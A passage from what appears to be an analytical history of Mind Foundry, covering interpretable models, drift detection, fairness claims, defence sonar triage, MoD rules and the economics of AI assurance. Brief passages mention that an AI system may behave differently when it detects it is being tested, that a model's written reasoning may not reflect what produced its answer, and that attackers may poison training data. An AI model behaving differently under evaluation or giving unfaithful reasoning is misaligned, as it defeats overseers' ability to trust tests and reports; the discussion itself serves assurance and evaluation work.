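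All this would matter less to an insurer if an interpretable model were accurate enough. A leading candidate is the *Explainable Boosting Machine* (EBM), which adds up one learnt curve per input and a term for each of a few selected pairs:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

A model of this form could represent Anna's premium as £400, plus £60 for mileage, £40 for the vehicle and £40 for the combination of the two. SHAP splits that last £40 between the two inputs, but this model would show it as a separate term. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the EBM as a "glassbox" model that gives exact explanations of individual predictions.

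Mind Foundry's insurance article mistakenly lists EBMs among "global model-agnostic methods", meaning techniques for explaining any existing model. An EBM is an interpretable model that an insurer would train in place of the black box, as Rudin recommends, and the article's classification hides that option. One could train an EBM to imitate a black box, but the article has a separate entry for such surrogates.

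Recent comparisons mostly support that option. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), Krishnamoorthy tested a new interpretable method on 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic. On AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, the new method averaged within 1.4 points of tuned boosted trees, and EBMs did slightly better than the new method. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM with four selected pairs outranked the boosting program XGBoost on a collection of regression datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, and EBMs were among the leaders in regression.

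However, EBMs are not always easy to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that their pair terms often have contours too irregular for a practitioner to check against domain knowledge. Still, for insurance pricing it seems reasonable to start with an EBM or a simpler model and use a black box only if it performs meaningfully better. The case for this approach is weaker for images and sound, where deep learning has larger advantages.

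Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is overrated. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, because they have evidence of how the machines behave. Shen considers the ability to run a model at will and test its behaviour both necessary and sufficient for trust, though interpretability can help when people haven't fully specified what they want from the model. But tests before deployment only cover the data available at the time.

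### How Continuous Metalearning is supposed to work

Mind Foundry's response to this problem is Continuous Metalearning (CML), the third pillar, which it sells in a product called Motion. An Innovate UK Smart Grant supported the research. The company says the software monitors deployed models for drift, updates them, trains them on new patterns from a few examples and keeps a history of each model.

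Mind Foundry uses "data drift" as the general term in the 2023 blog, where it includes changes in what counts as fraud, but a later explainer on continuous learning uses "concept drift" as the general term and includes data drift under it. Separating the two is clearer. *Data drift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs, and *concept drift* is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome being predicted.

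A common measure of data drift is the *population stability index*. It sorts an input into bands and compares each band's share in the training data, $e_i$, with its share now, $a_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Suppose that when an insurer trained a fraud model, 50% of its claims were small, 30% medium and 20% large. Repair costs then rise, changing the shares to 30%, 30% and 40%. The small claims add 0.10 to the index, the medium claims nothing and the large claims 0.14. The total is 0.24, just below the 0.25 that indicates a major shift by a common rule of thumb. The model may still work well if large claims are as likely to be fraudulent as before.

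Now suppose that the shares stay at 50/30/20, but fraudsters learn that the insurer checks large claims and switch to small ones:

| Claim size | Claims per 1,000 | Frauds before | Frauds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500 | 10 | 30 |
| Medium | 300 | 12 | 12 |
| Large | 200 | 24 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 46 | 46 |

The index is zero and the overall fraud rate is unchanged, but a model that sends large claims to investigators would now lead them to 4 frauds instead of 24. The insurer could notice the falling success rate of its investigations, but it would have to investigate some small claims to learn where the fraud had moved. Active learning can direct experts to such cases, provided it also samples claims the model rates as safe.

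Mind Foundry mentions statistical tests on both inputs and prediction errors, and "state-of-the-art drift detection techniques", but does not name the tests. The tests on prediction errors are the ones that could catch the second kind of change, but they need reliable labels, which can take years to arrive in fraud cases.

Once the software has detected drift, the developers have to decide how much of the old model to keep. The company's example is a microphone that identifies blackbird song and is moved to a new site partway through its deployment. Updating the model gradually would leave it influenced by background noise from the old site. Training a new model only on recordings from the new site would discard what the old model had learnt about blackbirds. *Transfer learning* adapts the old model's knowledge and combines it with a small number of labelled recordings from the new site.

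*Few-shot learning* does something similar for new categories, such as a newly discovered type of fraud. A conventional model might need hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, but a metalearning system can learn from a handful because it has already been trained on many other tasks. Those earlier tasks will help less if the new fraud doesn't resemble them.

The last part of CML is *model lineage*, a record of the data and earlier versions behind each model. If a customer disputes a past decision, the insurer can check which version scored the claim and what data it was trained on. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this kind of traceability as a precondition for auditing, because nobody can compute an explanation later without the right records.

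### The fraud case study

Mind Foundry's main public example of CML is *Using Continuous Metalearning to govern AI models used for fraud detection*, which appears in *AI assurance techniques* (2023), a UK government collection of examples from several sectors. Mind Foundry worked with the UK business of the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa to build a model that identifies suspicious claims, and deployed it with CML. The company says this improved the quality of the cases sent to triage and eventually to investigators.

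The case study gives no performance figures. A reader would want to know what share of the referred claims proved fraudulent before and after, how many honest customers came under investigation, and how a model without CML would have done. It does state a significant limitation: CML was built for batch predictions, which a model makes at intervals such as every hour or every week. (An undated product page, Mind Foundry's *Gain an edge, and improve upon it day after day*, lists both real-time fraud detection and CML as features, so the company may since have extended it.)

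Mind Foundry wrote the case study, and the customer is not a neutral source. In March 2023, the University of Oxford announced a joint laboratory between Mind Foundry and two Aioi Nissay Dowa companies (*Oxford spinout opens R&D lab to apply AI to global issues*). Nika Lee, the same insurance group's chief underwriting officer, gave the endorsement on Motion's product page.

The GOV.UK case study includes no statement about government endorsement. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, links to the case study from its catalogue but states that it does not vet or endorse the tools there. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Continuous Metalearning*, describes MOCA, a method by other researchers that combines metalearning with a statistical test for sudden changes in a stream of data. The entry lists Mind Foundry's case study as a use, but offers no evidence that the company uses MOCA.

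### Guaranteed fairness, decaying models and alignment

In the GOV.UK case study, Mind Foundry writes that CML "guarantees" that a model will continue to meet its fairness and bias metrics in production. No monitoring system can guarantee that for every metric. For example, suppose an ideal model checks two groups of 1,000 customers and flags everyone who commits fraud and no one else. At launch the fraud rate is 5% in both groups, so the model flags 50 people in each. It satisfies one metric that requires equal flagging rates across the groups, and another that requires equal rates of missed fraud and equal rates of wrongly flagged honest customers.

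Fraud in the first group then rises to 10%. The ideal model flags 100 people in the first group and 50 in the second, so the flagging rates are no longer equal. To flag 75 in each, it would have to miss at least 25 frauds in the first group and flag at least 25 honest customers in the second. An update could restore both metrics only by making the model flag honest customers at the same rate as fraudsters, which would make it useless. Mind Foundry warned in a 2023 blog post that choosing one fairness metric may rule out another. The company could promise to measure a chosen metric regularly and withdraw a model that fails, which would be a much narrower guarantee but still useful.

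Mind Foundry argues on Motion's product page that insurers need CML because "91% of models decay after the first year". It gives no source, but the figure very probably comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). They trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated deployments at random dates and compared the model's later errors with its errors at training. Performance degraded over time in 91% of them.

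The result is worrying, particularly because Vela and colleagues had chosen datasets without abrupt changes. The degradation ranged from gradual to explosive. But the study doesn't show that 91% of deployed models decay after a year. It has no one-year threshold, though the confusion may come from its models being trained on one year of data. None of the data came from insurance.

The study also complicates the case for CML. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after a year while a linear model remained accurate, so Vela and colleagues concluded that data drift alone should not trigger retraining. They recommend measuring errors directly and as often as possible, which Motion could help an insurer do. However, they warn that automatic retraining has its own risks, including a model forgetting what it had learnt, and note that many high-risk industries have avoided it. Mind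 Foundry advertises automatic updates and models that "get better" over time, but has not published results showing that they do. It also says that its techniques make AI resilient to data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the training data. Fraudsters have more opportunities to try this when a model keeps learning from new insurance claims, so the company would need to test that resilience too.

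Motion's slogan is "Build, align, and maintain AI that gets better over time". The product page does not define "align", which in AI safety usually means making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. CML can help keep a model accurate at its assigned task, but accuracy alone does not show that the model has learnt the right thing. *How Machine Learning Models Fail*, the second post in Mind Foundry's blog series, describes a neural network that seemed to recognise skin cancer about as well as dermatologists, but was largely detecting the rulers that doctors had placed beside lesions they already believed to be malignant. While doctors kept using rulers in the same way, the inputs would not drift and the accuracy would not fall. Researchers found the problem by using a post-hoc explanation to see which parts of the images influenced the network.

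## The move to defence and the company's view of AI assurance, 2025 to 2026

Most of the examples Mind Foundry used to explain its principles came from insurance, but the company says it decided to enter defence in 2021, the year of the roundtable. For a while it presented the two businesses side by side, and NTT DATA's *Interview Mind Foundry*, from around 2024, lists insurance, infrastructure and defence as the company's key markets. By August 2026 the company's home page and *Mind Foundry*, its profile on the website of the trade body ADS, were both about defence and national security. The home page still included the three pillars.

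There was money in the change. According to Thales' *The harness, not the model*, UK defence spending on AI and autonomy will rise from £380 million to £1.3 billion by the end of the decade. (Thales is a large defence contractor and a partner of Mind Foundry.)

The company advertises two defence products. SENTRY combines data from many sensors into a single picture of a battlefield. NIGHTINGALE analyses sonar data and picks out the contacts, or possible vessels, that most deserve an operator's attention.

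### What an explanation means for a sonar operator

Rotating machinery on a ship gives off steady tones, often at multiples of one base frequency. A part that turns 50 times a second might produce tones at 50, 100 and 150 Hz. Operators look for them on a *LOFARgram*, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time, where a steady tone appears as a line. In a case study with SEA, which makes the KraitSense sonar, Mind Foundry describes how NIGHTINGALE does this:

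1. Conventional signal processing turns the sound into a LOFARgram.
2. Machine learning models remove noise from the picture and extract the tones.
3. The software identifies the tones and maps them to harmonics, the multiples of a base frequency.

A good explanation could mark the three lines and label them as fitting a single source at 50 Hz. The operator could check this on the picture and consider whether a passing cargo ship would sound the same. Checking the explanation takes much less effort than repeating the analysis, and Sánchez suspected that this is what makes AI advice useful to radiologists.

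Sonar operators also have some time to make the check. Mind Foundry's article *The Intelligent Application of Machine Learning in Defence*, online by April 2026, says that saving 30 seconds makes little difference in anti-submarine warfare but could make an immense difference to the pilot of a fast jet or drone.

NIGHTINGALE may save much more than 30 seconds. The company tested it with Thales, the Ministry of Defence and the Royal Navy on Sonar 2087, which frigates tow. In one version of the case study, Mind Foundry wrote that the software cut the triage of contacts "from 15 minutes to mere seconds". The version online in June 2026, *Underwater Acoustic Intelligence with Thales*, no longer includes that figure. It claims a dramatic reduction in triage time and better accuracy, but gives no number for either.

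A single number might not help much anyway. The company's article mentions the F-score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are real) and recall $R$ (the share of real contacts that raise an alarm):

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Mind Foundry rightly warns that an F-score of 0.6 needs translating into the real world. A detector with that score might find every submarine but be wrong in 57% of its alarms, or it might never raise a false alarm but miss 57% of submarines. In the article, Mind Foundry also wrongly treats the F-score as a common way for a model to declare its uncertainty. The score summarises performance on a whole test set and doesn't show an operator how sure the model is of one contact.

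Missed contacts are the harder problem for human oversight. With KraitSense, NIGHTINGALE triages the data autonomously before remote operators analyse it. If the operators look only at the contacts NIGHTINGALE ranks highly, they will not see a submarine that it ranked low. Blind audits of low-ranked recordings, like those of low-scoring insurance claims, would help catch such misses.

Mind Foundry quotes an estimate that a sonar operator typically takes 14 years to become an expert. According to the ADS profile, NIGHTINGALE will help both new and experienced operators "resolve ambiguity instantly". New operators may gain the most from it, but they are probably also the least able to notice when it is wrong. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions harmed the judgement of inexperienced readers far more than that of experienced ones.

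### The Ministry of Defence's rules

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, applies to all the ministry's projects that include AI. In its wording "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice. Several of its rules bear on a product like NIGHTINGALE:

| Subject | Rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Models provide explanations and measures of uncertainty that the people involved can understand | Should |
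| Advice to operators | Projects identify the operator's other sources of information | Should |
| Important or risky decisions | A subject expert makes additional checks on the AI's output | Should |
| Test data | Developers keep training, test and verification data separate | Must |
| Updates | Teams test both existing and new behaviour | Must |

The company's principles fit the recommendations well. Mind Foundry's *Artificial Intelligence for Defence*, which went online in June 2025, promises interfaces for different kinds of user, and the ministry likewise wants explanations to suit the people who receive them.

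But the ministry does not insist on an explanation for each decision. It accepts that one can be "difficult or impossible" to give in human terms, and concludes that performance is what matters, so testing is critical. That is closer to Shen's view of trust than to Rudin's. A supplier with a black box and excellent test results could comply, so JSP 936 gives Mind Foundry less of an advantage over such a supplier than the company's marketing might suggest.

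The rule on expert checks limits how much time NIGHTINGALE can save. If the expert repeats the whole analysis, the 15 minutes are needed again. The ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

### Small models or one foundation model

A *foundation model* is a large model that developers train on broad data so that it can serve many purposes. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021, though Mind Foundry's article attributes it to generative AI companies. Mind Foundry accepts that large language models are promising for routine office work. For live mission data, it recommends breaking the problem into steps and using a smaller, explainable model for each.

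Its best argument is that a navy may have no recordings of the submarine it most wants to find, so a model has nothing to learn from directly. Engineers can instead build in what they know about how sound travels in deep or shallow water, in winter or summer, and about which components make up a vessel's signature. This is another form of the founders' Bayesian approach, using expert knowledge to make up for missing data. The argument doesn't rule out large models, though. Roschewitz and colleagues found that starting from a large pretrained model improved calibration when conditions changed, and a small classifier could be built on top of one.

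Mind Foundry goes further and calls foundation models "impossible to understand or explain", which is too strong. In 2025, researchers at the AI developer Anthropic traced how one of its language models named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated an internal representation of Texas, then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Foundation models are partly explainable, but an operator cannot yet count on an explanation when one is needed.

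The company is also inconsistent about what counts as an explanation. The defence article dismisses a "chain of reasoning" that the same model generates. Yet Mind Foundry's *AI Assurance Explained*, posted after September 2025, recommends chain-of-thought reasoning to guide generative systems towards explainability. The dismissal seems closer to the truth for high-stakes applications, because a model's written reasoning is not always what produced its answer.

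*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and all the variants in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

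This is relevant to anyone who wants a general model to read a LOFARgram, though Kelly and colleagues did not test sonar. It is not evidence that small models are better, because they did not test small specialised models and part of the drop is arithmetic. Any system with an independent 3% chance of error on each try gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. They also built the benchmark from prompts on which at least one model had failed, so error rates on ordinary work may be lower. A fair comparison would run general and small specialised models repeatedly on slightly altered versions of the same recordings.

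An explanation matters more when nobody can check the output some other way. Kelly and colleagues mention computer-verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. People can trust such a proof without understanding the model. A sonar classification has no equivalent check, and the crew may never find out what the contact was. The company's preference for explainable models is much easier to defend in this case than its general criticism of foundation models.

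### Changing one part without affecting the others

Mind Foundry also argues that engineers can refine one small model in isolation, "confident there won't be unintended consequences elsewhere". NIGHTINGALE's own sequence of steps shows why this doesn't follow.

Suppose engineers retrain the model that removes noise. It now removes more noise and scores better on its own tests, but it also erases the faint line at 150 Hz. If the final step needs three evenly spaced lines to recognise a source, it will find two and drop the contact. The engineers did not touch the final step, but it now fails because they have changed its inputs, in effect creating data drift inside their own system.

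Modularity does make failures easier to diagnose. An engineer can compare the picture before and after noise removal and see that a line has disappeared. A single large network may have no intermediate picture to inspect, which supports the company's related point that failures in big models are hard to diagnose.

JSP 936 requires teams to check after an update that the AI has not lost existing abilities, and to consider how failures could cascade between systems. Mind Foundry says modular design makes it possible to update software every 24 hours in wartime. That schedule would have to leave time to test the whole chain, perhaps by automatically replaying old recordings through it.

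### What AI assurance is worth

*AI Assurance Explained* acknowledges that assurance is hard to sell and describes much of the demand as "speculative or anticipatory at best". Many organisations want assurance but can't describe what good assurance looks like, and some have no system to assure yet. Others ask for monitoring features without knowing who in the organisation should be responsible for them. The post nonetheless opens with a forecast that the assurance market will grow from $1.62 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, more than doubling every year on average.

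*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) likewise finds that various factors limit both supply and demand. Ownership should be clearer in defence than elsewhere, at least on paper, because JSP 936 requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and each AI project to identify that officer.

The company then argues that if a model must return ten times its cost, and assurance must return ten times its cost on top of that, the value of assurance "may be just 1% of total system uplift".

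The post doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If a system adds £10 million a year, a tenfold return allows £1 million for the model. A tenth of that leaves £100,000 for assurance, which is 1% of the uplift. But the estimate treats this spending limit as the value of the assurance to the customer. If £100,000 of assurance returns ten times its cost, it is worth £1 million, or 10% of the uplift.

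Neither percentage reveals much about a particular system, because the value of assurance depends largely on the losses it prevents. If it lowers the yearly chance of a failure from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and the failure would cost $L$, its expected value is

$$V = (p_0 - p_1)\,L$$

Suppose the same system carries a 5% yearly chance of a £20 million failure, and assurance halves that chance. The expected saving is 2.5% of £20 million, or £0.5 million a year, which is 5% of the uplift. Other starting risks give very different answers:

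| Yearly chance of failure | Chance after assurance | Expected saving | Share of £10 million uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | £0.1 million | 1% |
| 5% | 2.5% | £0.5 million | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | £2 million | 20% |

The company's figure is right for the safest of these systems. Its commercial complaint could still be justified in the 5% case, because a customer who demands a tenfold return would pay only £50,000 for a benefit of £500,000. But demanding a tenfold return makes little sense for a safeguard, since people buy fire insurance even though it pays out less on average than it costs.

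The customer may also bear only part of the loss. If three quarters of the £20 million falls on other people, assurance is worth only £125,000 to the customer, though it still saves £500,000 in total. The company expects clearer regulation and real-world failures to increase demand for assurance. Regulation could make customers take other people's losses into account beforehand, while failures would increase demand only after someone had suffered a loss.

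### Built-in and independent assurance

For now, Mind Foundry thinks assurance software is best built into applications by qualified model builders, who already understand the data, the architecture and its limitations. It sees a possible role for third parties "at a high level". It also advises customers to appoint experts to assess what providers deliver.

The UK government put more weight on outside assurers in its Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap of September 2025. It planned a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for assurers, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Mind Foundry welcomed how few specifics the roadmap contained, because it thought the technology and the market were too young for firm commitments.

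Builders who assure their own systems have an interest in the result, and Mind Foundry sells the applications into which it recommends building assurance. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute told a conference that buyers "must have reasons to trust" a vendor's claim that its system is correct and fair, according to ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025). techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* argues that if the armed forces cannot characterise a system's failures themselves, they depend on the vendor to do it. The builder also chose the model's assumptions. Mind Foundry's post says that probabilistic programming can guarantee "correct uncertainty propagation", but that guarantee covers the calculation and would not detect a mistaken prior.

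External assurance also has problems. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* supports both internal and external assurance, but notes that outsiders need access to systems and documents, and that someone has to establish whether the assurers are trustworthy. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is more advanced than the science. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of advanced AI, where there are no settled methods to audit against. Like Mind Foundry, Cotra thinks the field is immature, but proposes that companies open their evidence to scrutiny. Military secrecy would restrict that scrutiny for a sonar product, though experts with security clearance could still see the evidence.

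The two kinds of assurance can cover different tasks. A builder is best placed to record model versions, report uncertainty and monitor for drift, because these features have to be built into the application. People who don't profit from a pass should decide whether the application passes, using recordings the builder has never seen. JSP 936 already describes a similar arrangement, in which a separate team verifies the model with its own data. It also recommends an independent ethics assurance mechanism for large or ethically risky projects.

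### Osborne on measuring and insuring AI risk

Maike Osborne has publicly expressed more urgency about AI assurance than the company has. These views are Osborne's own and mostly concern the most advanced AI systems rather than Mind Foundry's products. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, an Oxford comment piece of 21 September 2026, Osborne and Barez (2026) argue that society urgently needs better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI.

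In the Future of Life Institute profile, Osborne calls AI a "real existential threat" and argues that the ability to measure AI systems is falling behind the ability to build them. People are making important decisions from single benchmark scores without knowing how uncertain the scores are. Under the fraud-rate method from the start of this history, if two models score 98 and 96 on a 100-question test and each starts with a uniform prior, there is still about a 22% chance that the lower-scoring model is better.

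More questions would reduce that uncertainty but would not fix a bad test. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, many benchmarks have unclear definitions or weak analytical methods. Osborne adds that a system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so inferring its behaviour in use from test results may be impossible, even in principle.

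Osborne founded the Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford to work on these problems. One proposal is to apply active learning to the AI system itself by treating evaluation as a series of experiments and choosing each new test according to what evaluators already believe and the resources it would require. Osborne also wants safety claims to state their assumptions and when they expire, because a claim loses value as developers update the system it describes. For a sonar product updated daily in wartime, an assurance might not cover the next day's software.

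Insurance could put a price on some AI risks. Mind Foundry says in *Insuring Against AI Risk*, an interview with Osborne that was online by March 2025, that it is working with partners to explore how insurers could help protect people from these risks. Osborne argues in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that insurance would encourage AI adoption, reward responsible developers and spread risk across society, especially if it became mandatory.

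In the example above, an insurer covering the £20 million failure would expect to pay out £1 million a year without assurance and £0.5 million with it. It could pass on some of the saving as a lower premium, so the customer would see the value of assurance on a bill. The insurer would want evidence that the risk had really halved, and would have good reason not to rely on the builder alone.

So far insurers can rarely do this calculation. Insurance Edge's *AI Insurance is the Governance Conversation IT Leaders Can't Outsource* (2026) reports that insurers have too little loss data to price risks such as bias in general, though some underwriters can price a specific model or business process. Insurance also would not necessarily make systems safer. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of an AI insurance company asks whether insurers will spread good practice or "merely shield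 their policyholders from liability".
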